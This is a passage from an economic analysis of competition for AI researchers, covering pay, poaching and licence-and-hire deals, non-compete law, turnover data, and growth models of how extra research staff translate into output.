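If high pay comes from rich companies competing for the same researchers, it could fall without any change in researchers' skills. 宁 expects the premium to move elsewhere when a different part of the work becomes the bottleneck, and to shrink if the companies run short of cash. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, and Amazon's investment is about to exceed the cash its operations bring in. Even very high salaries are small beside this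 spending, but they come out of the same money.

### Does higher pay produce more research?

More spending on researchers produces more research only if it brings in more people, gets more work from them or moves them to places where they can do more. If the supply of labour were fixed and labs doubled their total spending on research pay, average pay would double. If supply instead had an elasticity of 0.5, so that a 1 percent rise in pay brought in 0.5 percent more labour, the same doubling would raise pay by about 59 percent and labour by only about 26 percent. In either case, a single lab could still gain a lot of labour by hiring researchers from the others.

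Goolsbee (1998) notes in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that most research and development spending goes on pay. Using survey data on wages, Goolsbee found that federal spending in the United States significantly raised the pay of scientists and engineers, because the supply of qualified people responded little. Physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely related to defence, gained most. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not get the same rises, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article on the findings. This makes it more likely that the defence money was the cause, since a general rise in engineers' pay would have reached them as well.

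Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how well government research funding works may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If an estimate is 50 percent too high, a programme estimated to produce three extra units of research actually produced two. The funding also displaced private research, because even a computer manufacturer that received no federal money had to pay its electrical engineers more.

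Frontier labs affect universities and smaller firms in a similar way when they bid up salaries. But the 30 to 50 percent range does not apply to the labs themselves, because pay is a much smaller part of their costs. Anthropic spent almost six times as much on compute and infrastructure as on staff in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the industry's pay is also stock, which mostly dilutes existing shareholders' stakes and leaves the lab's cash available for chips.

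High pay can still help the field when it moves a researcher to a lab with more compute, but paying more than the researcher needs to make the move doesn't help the field any further.

### Drawing people in over time

The main objection to applying Goolsbee's argument here is that high salaries increase supply by encouraging students to choose the subject and people in nearby fields to retrain. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that the effect of research subsidies depends on this response, and that governments should pay more attention to whether universities train enough people.

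There are some signs that supply is responding in China. One large company's core model team increased its intake of new graduates by 20 to 30 percent, according to a recruiter who spoke to 饶. Average pay in the leading graduate programmes rose by about two-thirds over a similar period. When supply responds slowly, pay should rise faster than hiring, which fits these figures. But one company's hiring is weak evidence about the whole market, and some of its recruits would otherwise have joined a competitor.

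Some recruitment only gets future researchers into work sooner. Liu Zhiyuan, a professor at Tsinghua University, says company recruiters have urged students in the university's language laboratory to give up their degrees and start work at once (cited in 饶). Students who accept miss the rest of their doctorates. High pay also cannot by itself create more places on large training runs, where people learn the scarcest skills.

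### The effect on universities

Sanders and Schneier argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that the bidding is bad for science. They worry that universities are losing the people who do research out of curiosity and who can criticise the industry independently. They cite a 2025 study that modelled moves from universities to industry using data from nearly seven million papers. Researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than researchers ten years in with average citations.

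The ratio compares two very different groups, and it does not show how many people leave or how much they are drawn by money rather than computing power. Lin Fan, the founder of the Chinese careers platform Maimai, had earlier concluded from the platform's data that pay is not the first concern of AI specialists, according to 饶. Lin said the top candidates care more about compute and data, the promise of the technical approach and the ability of their direct manager. If so, many would leave universities even if companies paid much less. Their departure could still slow the growth in supply, because they would have taught the next group of doctoral students.

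Sanders and Schneier also reject the idea that a lone genius is worth ten ordinary colleagues. They cite a study of papers from 1900 to 2011 in which larger collaborations had more impact, and note that Nobel laureates publish with increasingly large teams. This is a good reason to doubt that a lab can credit a saving in compute to one person. It is a weaker argument against Rosen's theory, in which a large operation makes a small advantage valuable. Someone who chooses the experiments for a team of 200 affects far more work than someone who works alone.

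As a remedy, they propose that universities raise the pay of doctoral students and junior researchers, limit the growth of star professors' salaries, and compete on intellectual freedom. They cite evidence that researchers accept roughly 20 percent less pay for industry jobs that allow them to publish than for comparable jobs that don't. That preference might keep some researchers in jobs where they can publish if the pay is fairly close, but it would do little to keep someone whom a frontier lab offers several times a professor's salary and more computing power than any university can provide.

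## How do firms win researchers from each other, and what do they gain?

A lab that hires a rival's researcher gains their labour and much of what they learned in the old job. The rival loses the labour but keeps most of the knowledge, because their former colleagues still have it. How much each firm gains or loses depends on how people move, how long they stay and how much of their knowledge is useful elsewhere.

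### Direct offers

Some company heads recruit researchers personally. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, compiled a wish list of recruits and visited people at home, sometimes with homemade soup, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Meta's offers included large cash bonuses and money to replace the stock that recruits would forfeit by leaving. It hired at least 16 scientists and engineers, 10 of them from OpenAI and the rest from companies including Anthropic, Apple and Google, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, spent eight months persuading Wu Yonghui to leave Google DeepMind, 华尔街见闻 reports.

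Some employers press recruits to decide quickly. According to The Verge's *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money*, OpenAI complained that its staff were getting "exploding offers" that expired within hours or limited whom they could discuss them with. Some Chinese AI companies pay new graduates a signing bonus of three months' pay if they start within a week, two months' pay if they start within two weeks, and nothing after three weeks. Short deadlines leave recruits less time to collect competing offers, which would push up their pay.

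### Hiring several people from one team

When a well-known researcher moves, colleagues often follow. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and that two other AlphaFold researchers soon joined him. People who move together already know how to work with one another, and as a group they remember more of a method than any one of them would.

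Some firms deliberately target a particular competitor's staff. An employee of a large Chinese developer told 36Kr that the firm was copying ByteDance's data organisation post by post and doubling the pay of anyone who joined. Someone at a large company said it had a list of a competitor's ten most important people and tried to hire each of them. If they refused, the company encouraged them to found a start-up and offered to help find investors. The competitor loses anyone who does this, even though the company hasn't hired them.

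### Licence-and-hire deals

A large company can take most of a start-up's best staff without buying the start-up. It offers jobs to the founders and key researchers individually, and pays the start-up for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. The start-up survives as a company and can still use the technology or license it to others. It uses the fee to pay its debts and its investors, who are usually paid before employees with stock options.

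By one count, there have been at least six deals in a little over two years in which a company paid a start-up for a licence and hired its staff, with disclosed prices totalling more than $40 billion. In one of the first, Microsoft paid the chatbot start-up Inflection $620 million for a licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue, and hired nearly all its staff. Early investors got back only 1.1 to 1.5 times their money, according to a review by the venture firm Founder Collective, and ordinary employees' options were worth almost nothing.

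In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal with the chatbot company Character.AI for a licence and the return of two founders who had once worked at Google. One of them, Noam Shazeer, became a co-leader of Google's Gemini models but left for OpenAI in June 2026, 22 months after the deal.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that October. Its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems, and it faced lawsuits from families who said their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The loss of its founders therefore only partly explains the bankruptcy.

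Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's technology. Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, points out that Disney had hired the start-up's previous chief executive and much of its technical team shortly before, so the start-up had lost its leaders twice. In December Character.AI agreed to sell what remained to a little-known buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, according to Dent (2026), in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. Siegler calls such deals a disaster. That description fits Character.AI, but it fits Google less clearly, because Google had Shazeer's help with Gemini for nearly two years.

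The largest deal came in December 2025, when Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a chip designer, and hired its founder and several other executives. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts the price at $17 billion, and 宁 puts it at $20 billion.

These deals appeal to buyers partly because they avoid merger review. American companies must notify the government before most mergers worth more than $133.9 million, but the American Action Forum, a think tank, notes that this rule applies only when the buyer acquires voting shares or assets. A non-exclusive licence does not transfer control of the start-up. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that regulators would therefore have to show that the deal worked as a merger even though it was not one on paper.

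The US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia designed the Groq deal to escape review. It could fine the company but is unlikely to try to undo the deal, according to Reuters. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began examining similar deals in January 2026. Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026) reports that an FTC commissioner said the agency can do so even when the companies have filed nothing. MLex (2026) reports that by June the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was saying the agency had become better at spotting such deals before they closed and was studying whether its existing powers were enough. Neither agency had announced a conclusion by early November.

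FTC commissioner Mark Meador worries that firms may hire people mainly to keep them from rivals, according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026). The European Commission is encouraging member states to refer acqui-hires to it even when the deals fall below the usual reporting thresholds.

### Compute, freedom and colleagues

Top researchers say they also care about computing power, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). A ByteDance researcher told 36Kr they had turned down a rival because it wanted one person to cover image understanding and part of a vision model. The researcher thought a single application of vision models could occupy someone for five years. Younger researchers in China often choose start-ups such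 as Moonshot and DeepSeek because working on the core training of a leading model will bring better opportunities later.

Tencent offers authority. For example, it put Yao Shunyu, a well-known researcher from Silicon Valley, in charge of its foundation models. Another incentive is an academic post. A doctoral student was about to accept another company's offer when a Shanghai start-up with university backing won the student over by promising a post at a university in the city.

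A lab can also lose this kind of appeal. Google DeepMind once attracted people who wanted to do open-ended science and publish it. According to a *Financial Times* report that Nolan cites, it has since introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers. A former engineer said that people who had joined a research lab suddenly had to build products. Current and former staff also mentioned rivals' cash offers, low morale and stock in companies about to go public, so it is unclear how many left because of the publishing limits.

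### Stock, cash and counter-offers

Researchers usually come to own the stock in their pay packages in stages over four years, a process called vesting. Anyone who leaves early forfeits the unvested stock. Meta's grants often depend on performance and may take longer than four years to vest, and some contracts reportedly require people who leave early to repay part of a signing bonus. A rival can compensate a researcher for what they forfeit, as Meta did, but if the researcher has $20 million in unvested stock, this adds about $20 million to the rival's bid. That deters a small start-up much more than it deters Meta.

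Employees of private companies can't easily sell their stock. In a tender sale, the company arranges for investors to buy shares from its employees, who get cash without waiting for a stock-market listing. Private companies' tender sales reached a record $18.4 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook figures that 宁 cites. When Anthropic held one in April 2026, its staff were reluctant to sell, presumably because they expected the price to rise. ByteDance has set a price for the shares tied to its chatbot and offers to buy them back. Tender sales give employees one less reason to leave, but those who have just received millions in cash also have less need to stay for their remaining stock.

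Firms also raise pay when rivals start recruiting their staff. At the end of 2025 ByteDance increased its spending on bonuses by 35 percent and its budget for pay rises by even more. It also introduced new job grades with higher pay limits, because the old limits were too low for its best-paid researchers. A general rise costs more than matching individual offers, since it also goes to people who would have stayed without it. By contrast, one of Anthropic's founders publicly refused to match Meta's pay.

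### Non-competes and trade secrets

A non-compete clause bars someone who leaves a firm from working for a rival for a set time. Under gardening leave, a departing employee stays on the payroll during a notice period but does no work. Both keep a researcher away from competitors while the researcher's knowledge goes out of date.

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters, voids nearly all non-competes, so a researcher there can move straight from one lab to another. The exceptions are narrow, such as the sale of a business. State law decides whether non-competes are enforceable because there is no general federal ban. In 2024 a Texas judge struck down an FTC rule against most non-competes before it took effect, and the FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025.

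Firms in California can still sue someone who takes trade secrets under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, but a court cannot use the act to stop a person from taking a job merely because of what they know. The act therefore protects a file of training settings much better than a researcher's memory of which experiments failed.

A lab may learn something from a job candidate even if it does not hire them. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work. It alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates, according to Axios. In China, 华尔街见闻 describes job interviews as the most frequent source of leaks, because some candidates explain how their current team works.

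In the United Kingdom, a non-compete is generally enforceable only if it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in length, scope and area, as Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform* explains. Courts decide this case by case, and the government worries that employees obey clauses that a court would reject. The options in its November 2025 working paper included a limit of about three months and a complete ban like California's, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Competition and Markets Authority prefers to ban non-competes below a certain salary and limit their length above it. Under that plan, highly paid AI researchers would still have to wait before joining a rival.

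In September 2026, Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former Google DeepMind staff, published an open letter signed by twenty founders against non-competes, long notice periods and gardening leave, according to the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA's *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції* (2026). On 9 October the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation. The Budget that followed gave employers little more detail, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*, so the old rules still apply. Ward-Brennan (2026) argues in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* that firms would respond to a ban with more gardening leave.

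China's Labour Contract Law allows non-competes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality, and employers must pay monthly compensation while the restriction lasts. Even so, nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed model division in about a year, and roughly 30 of them joined Tencent, according to *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves*. ByteDance may have chosen not to enforce its non-competes, or some of the specialists may never have signed one.

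### How often researchers move

Luke Metz left OpenAI in 2024 for Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz returned to OpenAI early in 2026 and joined Meta in late August. This second stay lasted less than eight months, very little time to take a large model from first experiments to release. In July, another researcher, Lilian Weng, became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year.

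Most researchers stay much longer. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, measured the share of each company's employees who were still there two years after joining. The British firm Zeki Data used public information on 20,900 people at ten companies to count arrivals and departures among research and advanced engineering staff.

| Company | Still there after two years | Arrivals for each departure |
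|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 |

Zeki's figure for Google DeepMind is for the third quarter of 2026, and its figure for Meta is for 2025. The ratio of hires to departures depends heavily on growth. Suppose two labs of 100 people each lose 10 in a year. If one grows by 20 percent, it hires 30 people, or three for each departure. If the other grows by 150 percent, it hires 160, or 16 for each departure, even though its staff are no more likely to stay.

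Google DeepMind's ratio of joiners to leavers was about 12 in the spring of 2023, so its position has weakened since then. Of the people who left in the past 12 months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2 percent of leavers and 15.6 percent of joiners, which Nolan reports as a net loss. But if two people join for each one who leaves, about 31 of these specialists arrive for every 19 who leave, so their number is still rising.

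宁 cites an August 2026 count by People in AI, a firm that analyses LinkedIn profiles, in which Meta hired 778 research scientists over 12 months and lost 785. Those losses came to about 19 percent of its researchers, the highest rate among four frontier labs. SignalFire's figure for Meta implies a similar loss of 20 percent a year. If 785 departures were 19 percent of the pool, the count covers about 4,100 people, so it is little guide to the few dozen whom Meta pursued with its largest offers.

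People in AI also gives Anthropic's researchers a median tenure of 0.8 years. That is close to the estimate for the company's whole staff, and it is again low because the number of researchers rose by about 150 percent in a year. These researchers had 12 to 16 years of work experience on average.

Another of the firm's figures, that nearly three-quarters of Anthropic's researchers had joined within 12 months, is harder to accept. If the total grew from 100 to 250, about 185 of them would be new, so about 35 of the original 100 would have left. Zeki's ratio, combined with similar growth, implies that only about seven of every 100 left. The two figures cover different periods, and People in AI may count some promotions or changed job titles as arrivals. It warns that the profiles are self-reported and that comparisons between companies show only a rough direction.

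### What a recruit brings

A recruit can remember the failed experiments that published reports leave out. Suppose a lab has tested 20 changes to its training recipe, at $2 million in compute each, and kept three. A recruit who knows the results could save a new employer up to $34 million by helping it avoid repeating the 17 failed tests. The real saving will be smaller, because the new employer might never have tried some of those changes and may need to retest others, since a change that failed with one set of data may work with another.

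The settings that worked at a recruit's old lab need adjusting for a different model, though the recruit may know which ones matter and roughly where to start. But in a large lab, most people know only their own part of the training process. Someone who worked on data may know little about how the lab keeps a training run stable on thousands of chips.

According to 华尔街见闻, hiring the right person can quickly close the gap between two firms' models. Its main example is Zhou Chang, who had led multimodal pretraining at Alibaba and joined ByteDance in the second half of 2024. Zhou's arrival reportedly brought rapid progress on models that handle images and video, and laid the basis for Seedance, ByteDance's successful video generator. The timing fits, and Zhou had done closely related work. But ByteDance also had an enormous amount of video from TikTok, and was hiring many other people and buying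 more chips, so it might have caught up without Zhou.

A move from Zhipu to Moonshot is slightly better evidence. Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5, joined Moonshot in 2026 and worked on training its K3 model to write code as an agent. Zhipu was strong in that area, so it is easier to identify what knowledge Cheng brought. It is still unclear how much worse K3 would have been without Cheng.

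Tencent's hiring would provide a stronger test, because about 30 people came from a single division of one rival, ByteDance's Seed. They included the head of Seed's visual AI platform, an infrastructure specialist and Feng Jiashi, who now leads Tencent's multimodal team. If know-how moves with people, Tencent's models should have gained on ByteDance's more in those areas than in others. Without that comparison, the hires show that Tencent values ByteDance's experience, but they don't show whether it has closed the gap.

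Tencent has also had trouble keeping people. It merged its language and multimodal divisions in late July 2026. In November its chief research scientist for the Hunyuan models resigned less than nine months after joining, and the former head of the multimodal division was leaving too. A recruit who stays nine months can pass on settings but has little time to build a team that can find new ones.

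The effect on ByteDance is also uncertain. One employee said that no one's departure has much effect there, because a second team can take over. Recruiters say that DeepSeek and Moonshot have lost far fewer people, and both have built strong models, so a firm can keep up without constantly hiring replacements from rivals.

### The effect on the field

When researchers carry methods to a new lab, the field wastes less compute repeating the same failures. The old lab usually loses less knowledge than the new one gains. This is the best reason to think that moves between labs speed up the field, and it applies even if the researchers are no more productive in their new jobs.

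A lab gains most from hiring a competitor's researchers when it is behind that competitor. A leading lab already knows much of what a recruit from a weaker competitor can tell it, although it can still combine good ideas from several places. If progress is measured by the best model anyone has, helping other labs catch up matters less, unless one of them later takes the lead.

Moving also takes time. If a researcher needs three months to learn a new lab's systems and then works productively for two years before leaving, learning takes up 11 percent of that time. Six months of paid leave between jobs would raise the unproductive share to 27 percent. If the researcher instead changed jobs every eight months without taking leave, it would be 38 percent. Occasional moves therefore take up little of the field's research time, but very frequent ones take up much more, and a long waiting period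 can use more time than learning the new lab's systems.

Departures also interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues who stay, who lose time as a result. The AlphaFold2 paper has 29 named authors in Zeki's data, and 13 of them have left Google DeepMind. ByteDance's second teams protect the company from such losses, but the field loses research time if two groups do work that one could have done.

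Frequent moves also make labs less willing to train beginners, though non-competes and gardening leave weaken this effect. Labs have to train people anyway, because researchers learn by working on models the company wants to build. Labs probably have the least incentive to provide slow training that yields no immediate product, such as teaching a new doctoral graduate to run large experiments.

Publishing would spread methods with less disruption than hiring, since a paper reaches every lab at once and leaves the team in place. When labs publish less, job changes become a more important way for ideas to spread, and researchers may also become more likely to leave. Google DeepMind's position in the job market worsened at about the time it tightened its publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think those rules may have made it less attractive as an employer. If they are right, a policy meant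 to keep methods from competitors has helped push people who know those methods to join those competitors.

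## How much faster does research go when staff are added?

After recruits have shared what they know of a rival's methods, their value to a lab comes from the research they do. Doubling the research staff usually less than doubles output. The size of the shortfall depends on how much researchers hinder one another and how quickly good ideas become harder to find. These two effects are easiest to see in a lab where new staff never have to wait for chips.

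### Jones's equation

Economists often separate the two effects with an equation from Charles Jones. In many growth models of the early 1990s, a country that employed more researchers would grow faster for ever. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted this, and proposed a modified model. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI, with algorithmic efficiency as the stock of knowledge:

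new ideas per year = constant × (staff)^λ × (existing knowledge)^φ

The exponent λ (lambda) is the parallelisation penalty. It determines how much faster ideas arrive today if more people look for them.

| λ | Speed with twice the staff | Speed with ten times the staff | Staff needed to double the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 times | 10.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 5.6 times | 2.5 times |
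| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times | 4 times |
| 0.25 | 1.19 times | 1.8 times | 16 times |

When λ is 0.5, a lab with ten times the staff is 3.2 times as fast, but each person achieves about a third as much as before.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Progress in AI is usually measured as a growth rate, such as a tripling of efficiency in a year. Dividing both sides of the equation by existing knowledge gives this growth rate as a constant × (staff)^λ ÷ (existing knowledge)^β, where β is 1 − φ. A fixed staff can keep up the same percentage growth indefinitely if β is zero, but if β is above zero, each further percentage gain takes more work than the last.

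A one-off increase in staff then raises growth only temporarily. A lab with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, whose efficiency starts at 1 and rises by 2 units a year, reaches 3, 5 and 7 after one, two and three years. With four times the staff from the start, it would work twice as fast and reach 5, 9 and 13. Its efficiency would grow fivefold instead of threefold in the first year, but by 44 percent instead of 40 percent in the third. The larger lab would stay ahead, with its efficiency approaching twice that of the smaller one.

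A lab has to keep adding people to keep its knowledge growing at the same rate. In the long run, knowledge grows at λ/β times the growth rate of its staff, if both are continuous rates. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, efficiency can triple every year only if the staff grows ninefold every year.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Computer chips are the best-known example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years for about half a century, a pattern known as Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

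Bloom and colleagues inferred the number of researchers from spending. In a 2017 working paper with the same title, they added up research budgets at 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided by graduates' pay to get the number of people the money could have hired. That number rose eightfold when they counted research most narrowly and 26-fold when they counted it most broadly.

The number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, or roughly 21 doublings. Each doubling took only about 14 percent more research effort than the one before, but over 21 doublings that compounds to a factor of 18. On these figures, if firms had instead quadrupled their effort once in 1971 and then held it steady, transistor counts would at first have doubled every six months. After about 11 years, doublings would have slowed to the actual rate of one every two years,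 and they would have kept slowing after that.

Research productivity has also fallen within individual firms. Bloom and colleagues followed 469 American listed companies over three decades, using sales growth as a rough measure of new ideas. Research effort at these firms rose 3.8-fold on average, while growth per unit of effort fell by a factor of 9.2. Only about 12 percent of the firms became more productive at research. Sales depend on much besides research, so these figures are weaker evidence than those for chips, but they make it seem less likely that a firm can avoid falling research productivity just because its industry is growing.

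All these calculations assume that λ is 1. If λ were 0.75, an 18-fold increase in effort would count as only 8.7-fold, and crowding would explain part of what looks like a shortage of ideas. Bloom and colleagues tried 0.75 as a check and still found falling productivity, but they note that economists have not agreed on a value for λ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies the same kind of equation to four AI labs and assumes λ is at most 1, but does not estimate it.

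### Why λ is usually below 1

Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of research, partly because some of them duplicate each other's work. Suppose a field has 20 promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random, without knowing what the others have picked. Ten researchers will test about eight different ideas between them, 20 will test about 13, and 40 about 17. The first doubling of staff raises the number of ideas tested by 60 percent, and the second by only 36 percent.

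A lab can reduce duplicated work by telling its researchers what their colleagues are working on. Rival labs don't share this information with one another, so the field probably loses more to duplication than any single lab does. If a lab hires from outside the field, its output may therefore rise by more than the field's.

Some steps also have to happen in order. If a project takes one person ten months, and three of those months go on steps that must be done one after another, ten people will need at least 3.7 months and a hundred will need just over three. A large lab can get round this by running many projects at once, but not when each project depends on the results of another. For example, researchers had to show that the Muon optimiser worked on small models before anyone could adapt it to large ones.

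Newcomers take up their colleagues' time. If a lab of 100 people hires another 100, and each newcomer needs a fifth of an experienced colleague's time, the original staff do the work of 80. While the newcomers produce nothing, the lab is 20 percent slower than before. Once they work at half speed, but still need the same help, it is 30 percent faster. Output doubles only when they work at full speed and need no help.

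Brooks's law is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, set it out in *The Mythical Man-Month* in 1975. The law applies to projects with a deadline, so it is a good reason not to add 50 people one month before a final training run, but a much weaker argument against hiring people who will still be there in two years.

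Brooks also pointed out that the need for communication grows faster than the staff. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 100 people form 4,950. If every pair in the larger group talked for five minutes a week, each person would spend more than eight hours a week talking. Firms avoid this by dividing people into teams. Ten teams of ten contain 450 pairs, and their leaders form another 45, which cuts the number of regular conversations by nine-tenths. But most people then hear about other teams' work through their leader, and two teams may test the same idea for months without knowing it.

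Average skill may also fall as a lab grows, if it hired the best people first. Bloom and colleagues partly allow for this by measuring spending, since less able researchers usually earn less and so add less to the total. A simple headcount weights everyone equally, which makes the return on extra staff look lower.

Bloom and colleagues expect duplication and falling skill to matter most when someone tries to double research within a year, and less when the increase is gradual. Several frontier labs have grown at least that fast, so λ is probably lower for them than it would be if the same growth were spread over a decade.

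### What a larger staff makes possible

Growth also has benefits that raise λ. A lab of 1,000 people, unlike a lab of ten, can spare one person to work only on fitting an optimiser's data into memory, and that person will become much better at it than someone who does it for two weeks a year. Some jobs also need a minimum number of people, such as watching a training run day and night for a month. If a lab is too small for such work, doubling its staff may more than double its output.

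Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Michael Kremer, who has considered whether λ might be above 1 across a whole economy because researchers help one another. They also cite evidence from another economist, Benjamin Jones, that inventors now file their first patents at a later age and work in larger teams than they used to. Jones attributes this to each person having more to learn before reaching the frontier. If he is right, larger teams are partly a response to the growth of knowledge, and a lab that refused to specialise would fall behind.

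Specialisation probably helps most when a lab is small. A lab that grows from ten people to 100 can fill jobs that nobody was doing, but by the time it grows from 1,000 to 2,000, it is mostly adding people to jobs that somebody already does, and the time lost to communication and duplicated work keeps rising.

### Losing a star scientist

Researchers can't easily measure λ by comparing large labs with small ones, because successful labs attract more staff. Some economists have instead studied events that suddenly removed scientists or brought in new ones.

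*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. It compared their co-authors with similar co-authors of eminent scientists who lived. After a death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The drop was largest for those who worked on closely related topics. It was not significantly larger for recent and frequent collaborators, which suggests that the co-authors mainly lost a source of ideas rather than labor.

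Each star had an average of 47 co-authors in the data. If these co-authors were about equally productive, their combined loss was equal to the work of two to four of them, in addition to the loss of the star's own work. A firm that values researchers only by their own experiments may therefore undervalue someone whose ideas help everyone else. The effect could be larger at an AI lab, where colleagues work together every day on the same model. But hiring a star may not produce a matching gain, because a new hire hasn't had years to build such relationships.

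A whole field can react differently. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared 3,076 small research areas where 452 star scientists had worked before their deaths to about 31,000 similar areas. The counts exclude the stars' own papers. Collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the area after the death, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more. Total output rose by about 5 percent, though the estimate is imprecise enough that the true change could be zero.

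Many of the additional papers came from outsiders to the area, and these papers were unusually likely to be among the most cited. The star's presence seems to have discouraged outsiders from entering. In an AI lab, a famous researcher's favourite approach could similarly crowd out the alternatives.

These results fit the distinction between a firm and its field. The people closest to a star lose, as a lab would, but others in the field may make up the loss. However, Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the 2019 findings to fields with a different structure, such as high-energy physics, where equipment is so expensive that a few huge teams do all the work. Frontier AI is more like that kind of physics than like biomedicine, because an outsider with a better idea for a large model can't test it without thousands of chips. AI researchers who leave a lab also usually join a competitor,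 so the field loses much less than it would if they died.

### The arrival of Soviet mathematicians

More than 1,000 mathematicians left the former Soviet Union after its collapse, and many settled in the United States. The two countries had specialised in different subjects during decades of isolation. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 for every American one in statistics. The newcomers therefore competed heavily with some American mathematicians and hardly at all with others.

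In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran used this difference to measure the effect. After 1992, Americans in the subjects where the Soviets were strong published less than their earlier careers would have predicted. They became less likely to write an outstanding paper, and the weaker ones more often moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the loss, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total amount of mathematics had risen much.

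Taken literally, this result would put λ close to zero. But Borjas and Doran trace it to limits on jobs, journal space and readers' attention. American universities had a limited number of posts, so a Soviet mathematician who got one often kept an American out. AI labs have created thousands of posts and do not need journals to approve their methods, so their new staff are much less likely to push others out of research.

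The study is a better guide to cases where researchers share a fixed resource. If a lab doubles its staff but not its research compute, people compete for chips much as the mathematicians competed for posts. The new staff may produce good work and still add little to the total, because some of their experiments replace their colleagues' experiments.

The émigrés' students also had more productive careers than other students at the same universities. But students of American advisers in the Soviet-dominated subjects lost more than the émigrés' students gained.

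### Large and small teams

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans compared the kind of work that teams of different sizes produced, using more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They counted a paper as disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the earlier work it drew on.

Wu and colleagues score each paper as (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c), where a is the number of later works that cite only the paper, b is the number that cite both the paper and its sources, and c is the number that cite only the sources. If a is 60 and b and c are each 20, the score is 0.4. A score of 1 means that the paper has completely displaced its sources in later citations, and −1 means that every later work that cites the paper also cites its sources.

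Small teams scored higher. They drew more on old and neglected ideas, and their work often took years to be recognized. Large teams more often extended recent, popular work, and other researchers noticed their results at once. Most of the difference remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same people in teams of different sizes, so original thinkers' preference for small groups does not fully explain it.

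Muon's history fits this pattern fairly well, since a handful of people proposed it and larger organisations made it scale. If other advances follow the same path, a lab needs both small and large teams, and a lab that adds people only to its largest projects may have fewer new methods to scale up.

The findings do not give a value for λ, though. Wu and colleagues compared one team with another, not one team of 50 people with ten teams of five. They also relied on citations, which measure a paper's influence on other papers. An improvement that cuts a lab's training bill by 5 percent may be very valuable to the lab without being disruptive.

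### The return to research in AI

Cunningham and colleagues make a more direct but cruder estimate for AI by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. They take both to be growing about threefold a year, so the ratio is 1. They call this ratio the return to research, and need it to judge whether AI could keep speeding up its own development.

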